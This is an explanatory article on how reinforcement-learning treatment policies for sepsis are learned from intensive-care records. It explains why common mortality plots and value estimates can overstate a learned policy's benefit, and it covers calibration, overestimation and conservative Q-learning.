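# Checking learned clinical treatment policies against observed patient outcomes

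## How a treatment policy is learned from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems in which a series of decisions leads to a delayed result. A program that learns to play Go makes many moves before it wins or loses, then uses the result to choose better moves in later games. Similarly, a hospital doctor chooses a dose, sees how the patient responds, chooses again, and may wait weeks to learn whether the patient lived. Researchers have therefore used reinforcement learning to look for better ways of dosing drugs and setting ventilators, particularly in intensive care, where monitors and staff produce very detailed records.

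The program learns a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each condition a patient may be in. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, reviewed 21 applications and likened a policy to a clinical protocol that takes more account of the individual patient. But physicians write a protocol from guidelines and established practice, whereas a program derives a policy from its own estimates of how well patients would do after each possible treatment. Because it cannot experiment on patients, it makes these estimates from a fixed set of past records, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The value of its recommendations depends on whether the estimates match what happens to patients, which is hard to check.

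### A hospital stay as states, actions and a reward

Sepsis has become the usual test case for learned treatment policies. It is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* use this definition, known as Sepsis-3, which an international consensus set in 2016. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, in *ICU-Sepsis*, cite an estimate that sepsis plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, intravenous fluid alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, so doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

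Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it brought no further improvement and only then starting vasopressors. NEJM Clinician reports that the 2026 international guidelines still put fluids before vasopressors. How much fluid a particular patient needs and when to start the drugs remain unsettled. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs, while vasopressors carry cardiovascular risks. Practice varies as a result, which makes the records useful because a program can compare how similar patients fared under different treatments.

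Researchers divide each patient's stay into steps, usually of four hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the problem of choosing the step length. Each step has a state and an action. The state is the patient's recorded condition, often described by more than forty variables, such as age, other illnesses, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. Many studies use a clustering program to sort these sets of measurements into several hundred groups of similar cases, and use the group as the state.

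The action is the treatment that the patient received during the step, reduced to the amount of fluid and the dose of vasopressor. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, divide each of these into five levels. The lowest level is no treatment, and each of the other four covers a quarter of the non-zero doses that doctors prescribed. This gives a five-by-five grid of 25 possible actions, which leaves out antibiotics and all other bedside care. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) still uses this grid, as do Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*.

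The last component is the reward, a number that scores the result. In the simplest version, it is zero at every step except the final one, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative or zero if the patient died. A 52-hour stay thus becomes thirteen states, thirteen actions and one final reward.

### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The return from any point in a stay is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

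G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes, but if γ = 0.99, a reward thirteen steps later counts about 88% as much as an immediate one.

A value estimate predicts a patient's return, which is known only when the record ends. V(s) is the predicted return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the predicted return from state s if the patient first receives action a. Both depend on how treatment continues afterwards, so a value estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which policy it assumes. The two most important policies are the clinicians' policy and the learned policy. The clinicians' policy, or behaviour policy in technical papers, is the pattern of treatment that produced the records. Researchers estimate it by counting how often doctors chose each action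 in each state. The learned policy is the rule that the algorithm derives.

The Bellman equation ties the value of one state to the values of the states that may follow it. In words, the value of a treatment now equals the average, over everything that may happen next, of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In symbols:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r + γ V(s′) ]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a patient in state s who receives action a moves to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The quantity in square brackets, computed from a single recorded step, is that step's Bellman target. Under the clinicians' policy, V(s) is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by how often clinicians chose each action there. The best policy always takes the action with the highest Q, so its V(s) is the largest Q value in that state.

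With a few hundred states, a computer can estimate every P by counting and then solve the equation directly. If the state is a long list of continuous measurements, researchers usually train a neural network to produce Q values that approximately satisfy the equation.

### A worked example

Suppose that patients can be in only two states, moderate and severe, and that doctors choose between fluids and a vasopressor. A hospital's records contain these invented counts:

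| State | Treatment | Times given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Fluids | 80 | 72 survived, 8 died |
| Moderate | Vasopressor | 20 | 16 survived, 4 died |
| Severe | Fluids | 75 | 45 became moderate, 30 died |
| Severe | Vasopressor | 25 | 20 became moderate, 5 died |

Let the reward be 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting. It is easiest to start with the moderate state, because every stay ends there one step later:

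- Q(moderate, fluids) = 72/80 = 0.90
- Q(moderate, vasopressor) = 16/20 = 0.80

Fluids have the higher value, so the best policy gives fluids, and V(moderate) is 0.90. The severe state pays no reward of its own unless the patient improves, in which case the patient is worth 0.90:

- Q(severe, fluids) = 45/75 × 0.90 = 0.54
- Q(severe, vasopressor) = 20/25 × 0.90 = 0.72

The learned policy is to give a vasopressor to severe patients, and fluids once they become moderate. Its value in the severe state is 0.72.

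Doctors gave moderate patients fluids 80% of the time, so V(moderate) under their policy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88. Of the 100 severe patients, 65 became moderate, so the value for severe patients is 0.65 × 0.88 = 0.572. The model therefore predicts that about 57% of severe patients would survive under the doctors' policy, compared with 72% under the learned policy.

Those percentages are valid because each stay in the example has a return of 1 for survival or 0 for death. The average return is therefore the proportion of patients who survive, and V is a predicted survival probability. Other scores need a conversion. If survival scores +1 and death scores −1, a survival probability of p gives an average return of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so p = (V + 1) / 2. The severe state in the example would then have a value of 0.44, which converts to the same survival probability, (0.44 + 1) /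 2 = 0.72. With rewards of +100 and −100, the formula is p = (V + 100) / 200.

With discounting, a policy's value no longer corresponds exactly to its death rate, because it also depends on how long patients stay. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximation for this case. Their rewards were +100 and −100, their discount factor was 0.95 and the average stay lasted 13 steps, so a reward at the end was discounted to about 51% of its size. Since 21% of patients died, the clinicians' policy should have a value of about 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30, and the paper's estimates agreed with that. The same calculation is a quick way to check whether other values are plausible. A value of 50 implies that almost nobody dies, and the value of 70 that Gottesman and colleagues obtained from one model would also require much shorter stays.

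### The AI Clinician

The best-known example of this scheme is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012, which had 17,083 suitable sepsis admissions. They tested the system separately on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units.

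The design differs from the two-state example mainly in size. The team described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, over at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and clustered these descriptions into 750 states. They used the usual 25 actions, a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and a discount factor of 0.99. The program counted how often each action led from one state to another and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. It then started from a random policy, computed the values, and switched to the action with the highest Q in every state, repeating the last two steps until the policy stopped changing.

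The resulting policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's recommendations. The paper's central claim was that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was on average reliably higher than that of the clinicians' treatments. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimates for the test hospitals were 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. These estimates rest on off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how patients would fare under another. Komorowski and colleagues also plotted mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses, and reported that it was lowest where the doses happened to match.

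About five months later, the team answered a critique by other researchers. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) described the system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients. They also defended using 90-day survival as the reward instead of the short-term goals their critics preferred, such as blood pressure. Survival is what patients care about, and better blood pressure or urine output has sometimes accompanied worse long-term survival.

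There is good reason to use mortality as the reward, but a single number at the end of the stay is then used to judge every decision along the way, and it is a noisy measure of their quality. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. Its method rewards signs of stabilisation during the stay and uses mortality only to evaluate the finished policy.

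### How large the gains look inside a model

Choudhary and colleagues built one such model, the ICU-Sepsis simulator, so that researchers could compare algorithms on a common problem. They used the same Boston database and largely followed the AI Clinician's design. The simulator has 716 states and 25 actions. Survival earns a reward of 1 and death earns 0, with no discounting, so the average return is the survival rate.

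| Policy in the simulator | Expected survival |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.78 |
| Clinicians' policy, estimated from the records | 0.78 |
| Optimal policy | 0.88 |

Raising survival from 0.78 to 0.88 would mean 12 deaths per hundred patients instead of 22. Few treatments in intensive care reduce deaths by nearly that much, which is a reason for caution. The gain is also entirely internal to the model, because the simulator scores the policy with the same transition probabilities used to optimize it.

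Random treatment does as well as the doctors because of a safeguard in the simulator. For each state, the simulator allows only actions that occurred more than 20 times in the records, and it replaces any other choice with a random pick from the allowed ones. A random policy therefore still chooses among treatments that doctors commonly gave to such patients. The 716 states may also be too coarse to capture why a doctor preferred one common dose to another, in which case the estimates would not reflect the skill in that choice.

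When Choudhary and colleagues loosened the safeguard by lowering its threshold from 20 to 5, the value used for the AI Clinician, the survival rate of the optimal policy rose to 96%, although only 77% of the patients in the data had survived. They called this unreasonably high and suspected that the policy was choosing rare actions that had turned out well by luck. For example, if six patients in some state received an unusual dose and all six lived, that dose would have a survival rate of 100% in the data, and a procedure that looks for the highest value would choose it. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide treatment.

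### The missing outcome

Each record contains only the outcome that followed the treatment the patient received. It does not show what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment (the counterfactual outcome), and better counting would not supply that information. The missing outcomes hardly matter in a video game, because researchers can run the new policy and check its score. Lu, Shahn and colleagues point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that the equivalent for a treatment policy is a randomised trial, which can be prohibitively expensive and unethical.

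In the worked example, 30 of the 75 severe patients who received fluids died. The model implies that a vasopressor would have saved some of them, but the only evidence for this is the outcomes of 25 other patients, who received one. If doctors gave those 25 a vasopressor for reasons that also affected their survival and are missing from the records, the value of 0.72 is wrong, and nothing in the table would reveal the error.

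The problem is worse when few patients received the alternative treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die because of how ill they are, so aggressive treatment gets a low value. There were no comparable untreated patients whose deaths could have lowered the value of doing nothing. Pei and colleagues describe a general tendency for a search for the highest value to favour the treatments that are hardest to verify from the records.

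The AI Clinician had some protection because it could recommend only actions that doctors had taken reasonably often. Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded treatment decisions matched the recommendation. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or less did.

In the same reply, Komorowski and colleagues described using their model to generate 2.5 million virtual stays under the clinicians' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model reproduces, on average, what happened under the treatment doctors gave. They could not make the same comparison for the learned policy, because the doctors in the records were not following it.

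## Plotting value estimates and dose differences against deaths

Developers of learned policies look for supporting evidence in the outcomes of patients whose doctors were not following the policy. Many papers include one or both of two plots. The first groups recorded treatment decisions by their value estimates and shows the share of patients in each group who died. The second shows how mortality varies with the gap between the dose the policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave. Neither plot measures what would happen if doctors followed the policy, though both are easy to draw and often look convincing.

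### Sorting recorded decisions by value

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, give a clear account of how to draw the first plot. They used the records of 14,012 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, 14.5% of whom died, and divided each stay into one-hour steps. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They sorted the patients' recorded conditions into 300 clusters and treated each cluster as a state.
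2. They used 80% of the data to estimate Q for each state and treatment.
3. In the other 20%, they labelled each recorded state 1 if the patient later died and 0 if the patient survived.
4. They sorted the recorded state-action pairs into groups by their Q values.
5. They plotted the average label in each group, which is its mortality, against its average Q.

For the second step they used an algorithm called SARSA. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items that the algorithm takes from the records for each update:

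Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the patient's next state and a′ is the treatment the doctor gave in that state. The square brackets contain the difference between the Bellman target and the current estimate, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate towards the target. Since a′ comes from the records, SARSA estimates returns under the clinicians' policy. An algorithm that searches for the best policy would instead use the highest Q value in s′, even if the doctor chose a different treatment.

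If the estimates are good, the curve should slope downwards, with lower mortality at higher values, as it does in Yu and Huang's plot. A Q value of zero corresponded to a mortality of 14.6%, close to that of the whole cohort.

The invented hospital in the previous section gives a small version of the curve. Under the doctors' policy, a moderate patient has a value of 0.88. A severe patient who receives fluids has a 60% chance of becoming moderate, so giving fluids has a Q of 0.60 × 0.88 = 0.528. With a vasopressor the chance is 80%, so the Q is 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704.

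| Recorded decision | Q under the doctors' policy | Expected mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, fluids | 0.528 | 47.2% |
| Severe, vasopressor | 0.704 | 29.6% |
| Moderate, vasopressor | 0.80 | 20% |
| Moderate, fluids | 0.90 | 10% |

If the hospital went on treating similar patients in the same way, their outcomes would fall close to a straight downward line.

A curve drawn from the patients used to train the model is weaker evidence than one drawn from held-out patients, because the value estimates may reflect chance variation in the training patients' outcomes. Yu and Huang kept a fifth of their data for the curve, as did Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, an early source of the method. Komorowski and colleagues instead drew the AI Clinician's curve from the 13,666 patients on whom they had trained the model. Su, Li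 and colleagues (2022) also used their training data in *Establishment and Implementation of Potential Fluid Therapy Balance Strategies*, a study of sepsis patients at a Beijing hospital.

The number of points on such a plot can also mislead, because a group with hundreds of points may represent only a few patients. With hourly steps, a patient who stays for three days contributes 72 points, all with the same label. The problem is likely to be worst at the low end of the scale. Raghu and colleagues found that their curve did not fall steadily there, and attributed this to a shortage of examples. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, avoids the repetition by averaging the Q values over each stay and sorting whole stays into groups.

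### A correct ranking with wrong survival rates

A model is well calibrated if its predictions match outcomes, so that among patients with a predicted survival of 80%, about 80% survive. A downward slope in this plot shows only that the model has put the groups in roughly the right order. Raghu and colleagues nevertheless described their model as apparently well calibrated based on this plot, and Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their plot confirmed good calibration.

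Suppose that a model sorts 1,000 patients into five groups of 200. Rewards follow the earlier worked example, so the value estimate is a predicted survival rate. These figures are invented:

| Group | Predicted survival | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest value) | 60% | 80 | 52 | 74% |
| 2 | 72% | 56 | 44 | 78% |
| 3 | 84% | 32 | 36 | 82% |
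| 4 | 95% | 10 | 28 | 86% |
| 5 (highest value) | 99% | 2 | 20 | 90% |

The ranking is perfect, so a plot of observed mortality against predicted value would slope steadily downwards. The predicted total of 180 deaths is also correct. But the top group has ten times as many deaths as the model predicts, and the bottom group has 28 fewer than predicted.

These errors matter when a doctor uses the values to choose a treatment. The predictions for groups 1 and 2 differ by 12 percentage points, but the observed survival rates differ by only 4. If the model exaggerates differences between treatments in the same way, a small advantage will look like a large one. Formal measures of calibration error would detect this problem, which is not visible in the slope.

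Many published curves could not reveal such an error because their horizontal axis does not show a survival rate. Yu and Huang based their rewards on changes in measurements such as blood pressure and lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. A return of zero does not correspond to any particular survival rate until the researchers look up what happened to patients whose decisions scored about zero.

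### Reading a policy's mortality off the curve

Researchers often then use the curve to convert a learned policy's estimated average return into a mortality rate. They find the return on the horizontal axis and read off the corresponding mortality. Raghu and colleagues estimated in this way that their learned policy could reduce hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points from 13.7%. DeepEN used the same procedure in 2025 to convert the values of four feeding policies, one of them random.

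Yu and Huang trained seven policies, each with a different reward function. They estimated each policy's average return with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the returns with weights on the recorded treatments. The best policy had a return of 0.2307, which corresponded to a mortality of 11.3% on the curve. The clinicians' return of −0.0294 corresponded to 14.5%. The worst policy's return corresponded to 17.2%, so the method does not give every learned policy a lower mortality than the clinicians. If the estimate for the best policy is right, that policy would save about three more patients in every hundred than the clinicians did.

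Using the curve to convert the learned policy's return into a mortality rate is unsafe, mainly because the curve compares different patients, all treated by doctors. Mortality was about 11% for decisions with a return near 0.23, but those patients may have been less ill to begin with. The learned policy's return of 0.2307 is an estimate for the full mix of sicker and healthier patients under different treatment. The curve doesn't show that treating sicker patients differently would lower their mortality to that of healthier ones.

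Any error in the estimated return also causes an error in the mortality figure. If the doubly robust estimator had mistakenly produced a higher return, the death rate read from the curve would have been even lower. Yu and Huang report a margin of ±0.4 percentage points for the 11.3% figure, but that margin cannot account for the possibility that a curve drawn under the clinicians' policy does not apply to the learned one.

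Averaging returns before converting them to mortality can also give the wrong figure. For example, a curve might show mortality of 50% at a return of 0, 10% at a return of 10 and 6% at a return of 20. If half the patients have a return of 0 and half have a return of 20, the average return is 10, for which the curve gives a mortality of 10%. The actual mortality would be 28%, the average of 50% and 6%. Raghu and colleagues checked their conversion on the doctors' own treatment and obtained 13.9%, very close to the true 13.7%. This supports using the conversion for the doctors' policy, but a new policy may distribute returns differently among patients.

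Finally, the doubly robust estimate and the values on the curve are comparable only if both use the same reward function, which puts them on the same scale. Readers should check this whenever a paper compares policies trained on different rewards.

### Whose value the outcomes test

Doctors chose the treatments, so the recorded deaths can test SARSA's values but not those of the learned policy. Raghu and colleagues likewise describe their death labels as the truth about what happens under the physicians' policy.

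The invented hospital shows how little readers can learn about the learned policy from the curve. One possible explanation of the hospital's records is that the vasopressor helped severe patients, in which case the learned policy would bring their survival to the predicted 72%.

The other explanation is the hidden selection described in the previous section, in which doctors gave the vasopressor to stronger patients and the choice of drug made no difference. In that case, 65 of every 100 severe patients would improve whichever drug they received. Their survival under the learned policy would be 0.65 × 0.90, or 58.5%, barely above the doctors' 57.2%. Both explanations produce the same records, SARSA values and mortality curve, so the plot would look perfect even if the learned policy offered almost no improvement.

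Readers can easily lose track of which policy a value is based on. Raghu and colleagues criticised earlier work for judging a learned policy by averaging the clinicians' Q values for the recommended treatments. Those values estimate the result of following the recommendation once and then returning to the clinicians' usual practice. For a severe patient in the invented hospital, this value is 0.704, whereas the model's value for following the learned policy throughout is 0.72. The gap is small because the stay has only two steps, but it could be much larger with many decisions.

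*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) goes beyond its evidence in a different way. It shows that mortality falls steadily as the Q value of the clinicians' recorded actions rises, and concludes that a policy with a higher value has a lower expected mortality. But the evidence compares recorded decisions, some of which involved much sicker patients than others, whereas the conclusion is about changing the policy for the same patients.

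Severity of illness alone can produce a steep slope. The same paper uses a mortality index, a model that predicts death from a patient's physiological measurements. The index has an area under the curve of 0.85, so it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor 85% of the time. Plotting mortality against this index would give a steep slope, but the index does not compare treatments. Q values can likewise predict death well because they reflect how ill patients are, even when they rank the available treatments incorrectly.

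*medDreamer* (2025) reports a clearer relationship between expected return and mortality than the clinician baseline shows, in both sepsis and mechanical ventilation. It calls this better risk stratification, meaning better separation of high-risk from low-risk patients, which is a fair description of what the plots measure. This could help a hospital identify which patients need attention, but it does not establish that the recommended treatments are better.

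*medR* uses a similar plot to check its reward, which is given for signs of stabilisation. If those signs are well chosen, patients who accumulate more reward should die less often. The comparison rightly leaves out methods whose rewards already include mortality, because a large penalty for death makes the total lower for patients who died, whatever else the reward measures.

### When higher returns go with worse outcomes

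Because severity makes a downward slope easy to obtain, a model that fails to produce one is suspect. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, found several such failures when they compared their own method with five existing algorithms. They used the records of 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database, and of 1,601 people with type 2 diabetes at a Singapore hospital. The bad outcome was death for sepsis and, for diabetes, a final HbA1c of 7% or more, a sign that average blood sugar had been too high over the preceding months.

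In sepsis, three of the five existing algorithms sometimes assigned higher returns to patients with a higher risk of death. In diabetes, four of the five did not keep the expected slope, including D3QN, a deep Q-network that had behaved as expected in sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an algorithm that passes this check for one disease will pass it for another. Perera and colleagues' own method had the expected slope in both diseases.

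The algorithms with faulty curves still received favourable outcome estimates. Perera and colleagues grouped patients by expected return and used the mortality in each group to estimate each policy's death rate. In sepsis, the estimates for the three algorithms with faulty curves were 16.0%, 18.3% and 18.6%, all below the clinicians' rate of 21.4%. In diabetes, neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ) had the best estimated result of the five existing methods, although its curve also failed. There is little reason to trust a mortality estimate based on expected return if a higher return can mean a greater risk of death.

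The methods disagreed even when the slope was correct. D3QN had the lowest estimated sepsis mortality of the existing algorithms, at 14.8%, which suggests that it would save many lives. But an estimate based on importance weights gave it a value of 3.47, compared with 9.40 for the clinicians, which suggests that it would do worse than they did.

The seriousness of a wrong slope depends partly on which policy the value assumes. If Q is meant to predict survival under the clinicians' policy, survival must rise with Q, apart from chance variation. A clear reversal in a large group of new patients shows that the value model is wrong, and its developers should reject or repair it.

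If Q assumes the learned policy, a reversal is not strictly a contradiction, because the model might assign high values to patients whom doctors treat badly but the policy would save. That would be a remarkable discovery, and the recorded outcomes could not confirm it. Ordinary causes are much more likely, such as too few patients in a group, a reward with little connection to the outcome, or a network that has not learned stable values. Nobody should use the model's values to compare treatments until the developers have found the cause.

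### Mortality and the gap between doses

The second common plot compares the doses patients received with the doses the policy recommended. For each patient in the 128 test units, Komorowski and colleagues subtracted the dose the AI Clinician suggested from the dose the patient received. They averaged this difference over the stay and plotted mortality against it, separately for fluids and vasopressors. In both plots, mortality was lowest when the difference was near zero and rose as the difference grew in either direction.

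Imperial College London publicized the result in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. In it, Aldo Faisal, the senior author, said that patients had a better chance of survival when the doctor's decision matched the system's recommendation. That correctly describes a pattern in the records, but the headline implies a stronger claim, that using the system could improve survival.

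There may be another reason for the pattern. In the paper's data, patients received a vasopressor dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time but, as noted earlier, received any vasopressor only 17% of the time. Even if every one of those doses matched, the remaining 41 percentage points must come from times when patients received none. At least 70% of the matches therefore involved patients who were not on the drug. Such patients are usually less ill than those who need it, and would have lower mortality under almost any sensible policy.

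Averaging over the stay is also a problem because excesses and deficits cancel out. A patient who received far more vasopressor than recommended on the first day and far less on the second could have an average difference of zero, and would count as having received the recommended treatment.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) avoids this cancellation by calculating the dose difference at every time step. It also plots patients separately by SOFA score, which measures how badly the organs are failing. Among patients with medium scores, mortality was low when the difference was zero, which the paper took as a sign that the policy might be valid. The pattern was weak for the sickest patients. The paper suggested that there might be too little data, or that a good policy was harder to learn for these patients, and cautioned against relying on the model in such cases.

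Su and colleagues applied the method to fluid balance, the difference between the amounts of fluid entering and leaving the body. Mortality was lowest when the actual balance was close to the recommended one. They also examined 399 later patients and found the fewest deaths where the model had recommended removing fluid and the patient had lost fluid. They interpreted this as evidence of the model's practical value.

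However, doctors tend to remove fluid once a patient has stabilised, as Su and colleagues explain when they describe the phases of shock treatment. Patients who are ready to lose fluid should have low mortality whether or not a model recommended removing it. Su and colleagues acknowledge that vasopressor use, heart function and changes in severity may have influenced their results.

### Uninformative policies with the same curve

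Gottesman and colleagues tested the dose plot by comparing their learned policy for sepsis with a policy that chose doses at random and one that never gave any treatment. The learned policy produced the usual U shape, with the lowest mortality at a dose difference of zero. The other two policies produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the curves of all three were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference is the dose that the patient received. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so mortality rises with the difference. Mortality is lowest at a difference of zero because patients who needed no treatment were less likely to die.

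The learned policy's curve resembled this one because of how researchers divide doses into levels. Most non-zero doses were small compared with the few very large ones, so all but the highest level lie close to zero. In the AI Clinician, for example, the two lowest non-zero levels of fluid cover 1 to 50 and 50 to 180 millilitres per four hours, while the horizontal axis of the fluid plot extends to 1,200 in each direction. On that scale, a recommendation from either level is hard to distinguish from no fluid. Gottesman and colleagues found that only recommendations of the highest level visibly changed their curves.

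The shape can also arise without this problem of scale. Suppose that a hospital has 900 mild patients, none of whom receives a drug, and 45 of them die. It also has 300 severe patients. A hundred of these receive no drug, a hundred receive a medium dose and a hundred receive a high dose, and 40 die in each group. The drug has no effect on survival. Now consider three policies that all recommend no drug for mild patients but disagree about severe ones:

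| Recommendation for severe patients | Mortality when given less | Mortality when given the recommended dose | Mortality when given more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | No such patients | 8.5% | 40% |
| Medium dose | 40% | 8.5% | 40% |
| High dose | 40% | 8.5% | No such patients |

Whichever policy the researchers examine, the patients who received the recommended dose are the 900 mild patients and 100 of the severe ones. Of these 1,000 patients, 85 died (8.5%), compared with 40% of the remaining patients, who are all severe. For the policy that recommends a medium dose, the plot of mortality against dose difference is a perfect V, although no dose in the example does any good or harm.

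Separating the patients by severity would show that the pattern is misleading here, because mortality among severe patients is 40% at every dose. Severity groups in real data are never this uniform. Perera and colleagues used three bands of SOFA score, and the middle band, from 5 to 15, was wide enough to include patients with very different chances of survival. Their method generally produced the expected V shape, but in the most severe band one version failed for vasopressors and another failed for fluids. They attributed these failures to the small number of patients in that band. As in the 2017 study, the evidence was weakest for the patients with the most severe organ failure.

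*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a random policy as a control, as Gottesman and colleagues did, but gets a different result. It combines the differences in fluid and vasopressor doses into a single distance and adjusts the outcomes with a statistical model. Greater distance from the learned policy was associated with higher mortality. For the random policy, the associations were weak or inconsistent for all outcomes in both datasets. This is evidence that a random policy does not always reproduce the pattern, and that variation in doses alone did not cause it.

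A random policy is a fairly weak control, though, because its recommendations don't depend on how ill the patient is. Each policy in the example above recommends no drug for mild patients and so matches their treatment. A stronger control would base doses on severity but use no information about which doses work. The 2026 paper also compares its policy with two others, one trained on mortality and one on organ failure and lactate. The coefficients linking distance to mortality were 0.48 for the new policy and about 0.50 for the other two, so the test gave almost no basis for choosing between them.

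The dose plot can also make a good policy look bad. If doctors reserve a beneficial dose for patients who are already close to death, mortality may be highest among patients whose treatment matches the recommendation. When mortality is not lowest at a dose difference of zero, that is a reason to examine the patients concerned, but it is weaker evidence of a fault than a value model that ranks patients in the wrong order. Gottesman and colleagues considered dividing the doses into equal intervals and concentrating on a narrower range, but noted that this would leave very few observations for the sickest patients. They recommend avoiding such informal measures altogether. Where quantitative evaluation is difficult, they suggest asking expert clinicians whether the policy makes sense and comparing it with the medical literature.

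## Measuring and correcting the calibration of value estimates

The mortality plots test whether value estimates rank patients correctly, but not whether the values are accurate. Simple arithmetic exposes some errors in the values, but finding most of them requires comparing the values with patient records.

### Values outside the possible range

The simplest test is whether a value estimate falls within the range of possible returns. If survival earns 1, death earns 0 and there are no other rewards, every return lies between 0 and 1. A Q-value of 1.4 is therefore an error, whatever the patient's condition. If survival earns +100 and death earns −100, the range is −100 to +100.

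The test is weaker when patients earn rewards at every step, because the possible range is much wider. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained ventilator policies with hourly rewards. Each hour earned between 0 and 1 for keeping measurements such as blood pH within safe limits, minus a fixed penalty of 1, plus a bonus for days spent alive and off the ventilator. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first two components could total between −100 and 0 over a very long stay. The clinicians' policy had an estimated value of −8.83, so an estimate could be several times too low and still fall within the possible range.

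### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Impossible values usually arise when an algorithm learning a new policy searches for the best treatment. The algorithm puts the highest estimated Q-value in the next state into its Bellman target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that the algorithm uses the same estimates to choose an action and to score it, so it tends to choose actions whose estimated values are too high.

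Suppose that three treatments each give an 80% chance of survival, and that a hospital has tried each of them on five patients. Each estimated survival rate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages about 94%. There is a 70% chance that at least one treatment has a perfect record. With 500 patients per treatment, the highest rate would average only about 81.5%. The highest estimate overstates the true chance of survival most when there are many treatments and few patients per treatment.

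The error then spreads to earlier steps because the inflated value becomes part of the target for the preceding state, where the algorithm again picks the highest estimate, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by choosing the action with one set of estimates and scoring it with another, so a treatment overestimated by chance in the first set gets an ordinary score in the second. But the common neural-network version, Double DQN (DDQN), only partly removes the bias.

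In the hospital example, inflation cannot push a value above 1, because each estimate is an average of real outcomes. A neural network has no such limit. It produces a Q value for every action, even those that no similar patient received, and for those actions there are no outcomes to correct the estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem extrapolation error and warns that such estimates may be arbitrarily poor.

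### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), deliberately lowers the values of actions that the records do not support. During training, it adds a penalty to the usual Bellman error. A common form of the penalty for one recorded step is:

α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The sum covers all possible actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm smoothly approximates the highest Q in the state, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher Q than the one the doctor chose.

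For example, suppose that the recorded action has a Q-value of 0.8 and two other actions have values of 0.7 and 1.4. The penalty pushes the 1.4 down about twice as hard as the 0.7, and pushes the recorded action's value up. The Bellman error limits this upward push by pulling the recorded action's value towards what happened to the patient.

The method guarantees that the estimated value, averaged over the actions a policy takes, is no higher than the true value, but it may be much lower. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the underestimate grows with the difference between the learned policy and the one that produced the data. For a policy that always gives one treatment, the paper's measure of this difference is 1/p − 1, where p is the share of similar cases in which doctors gave that treatment. The measure is 1 if doctors gave the treatment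 in half of those cases and 19 if they gave it in 5% of them.

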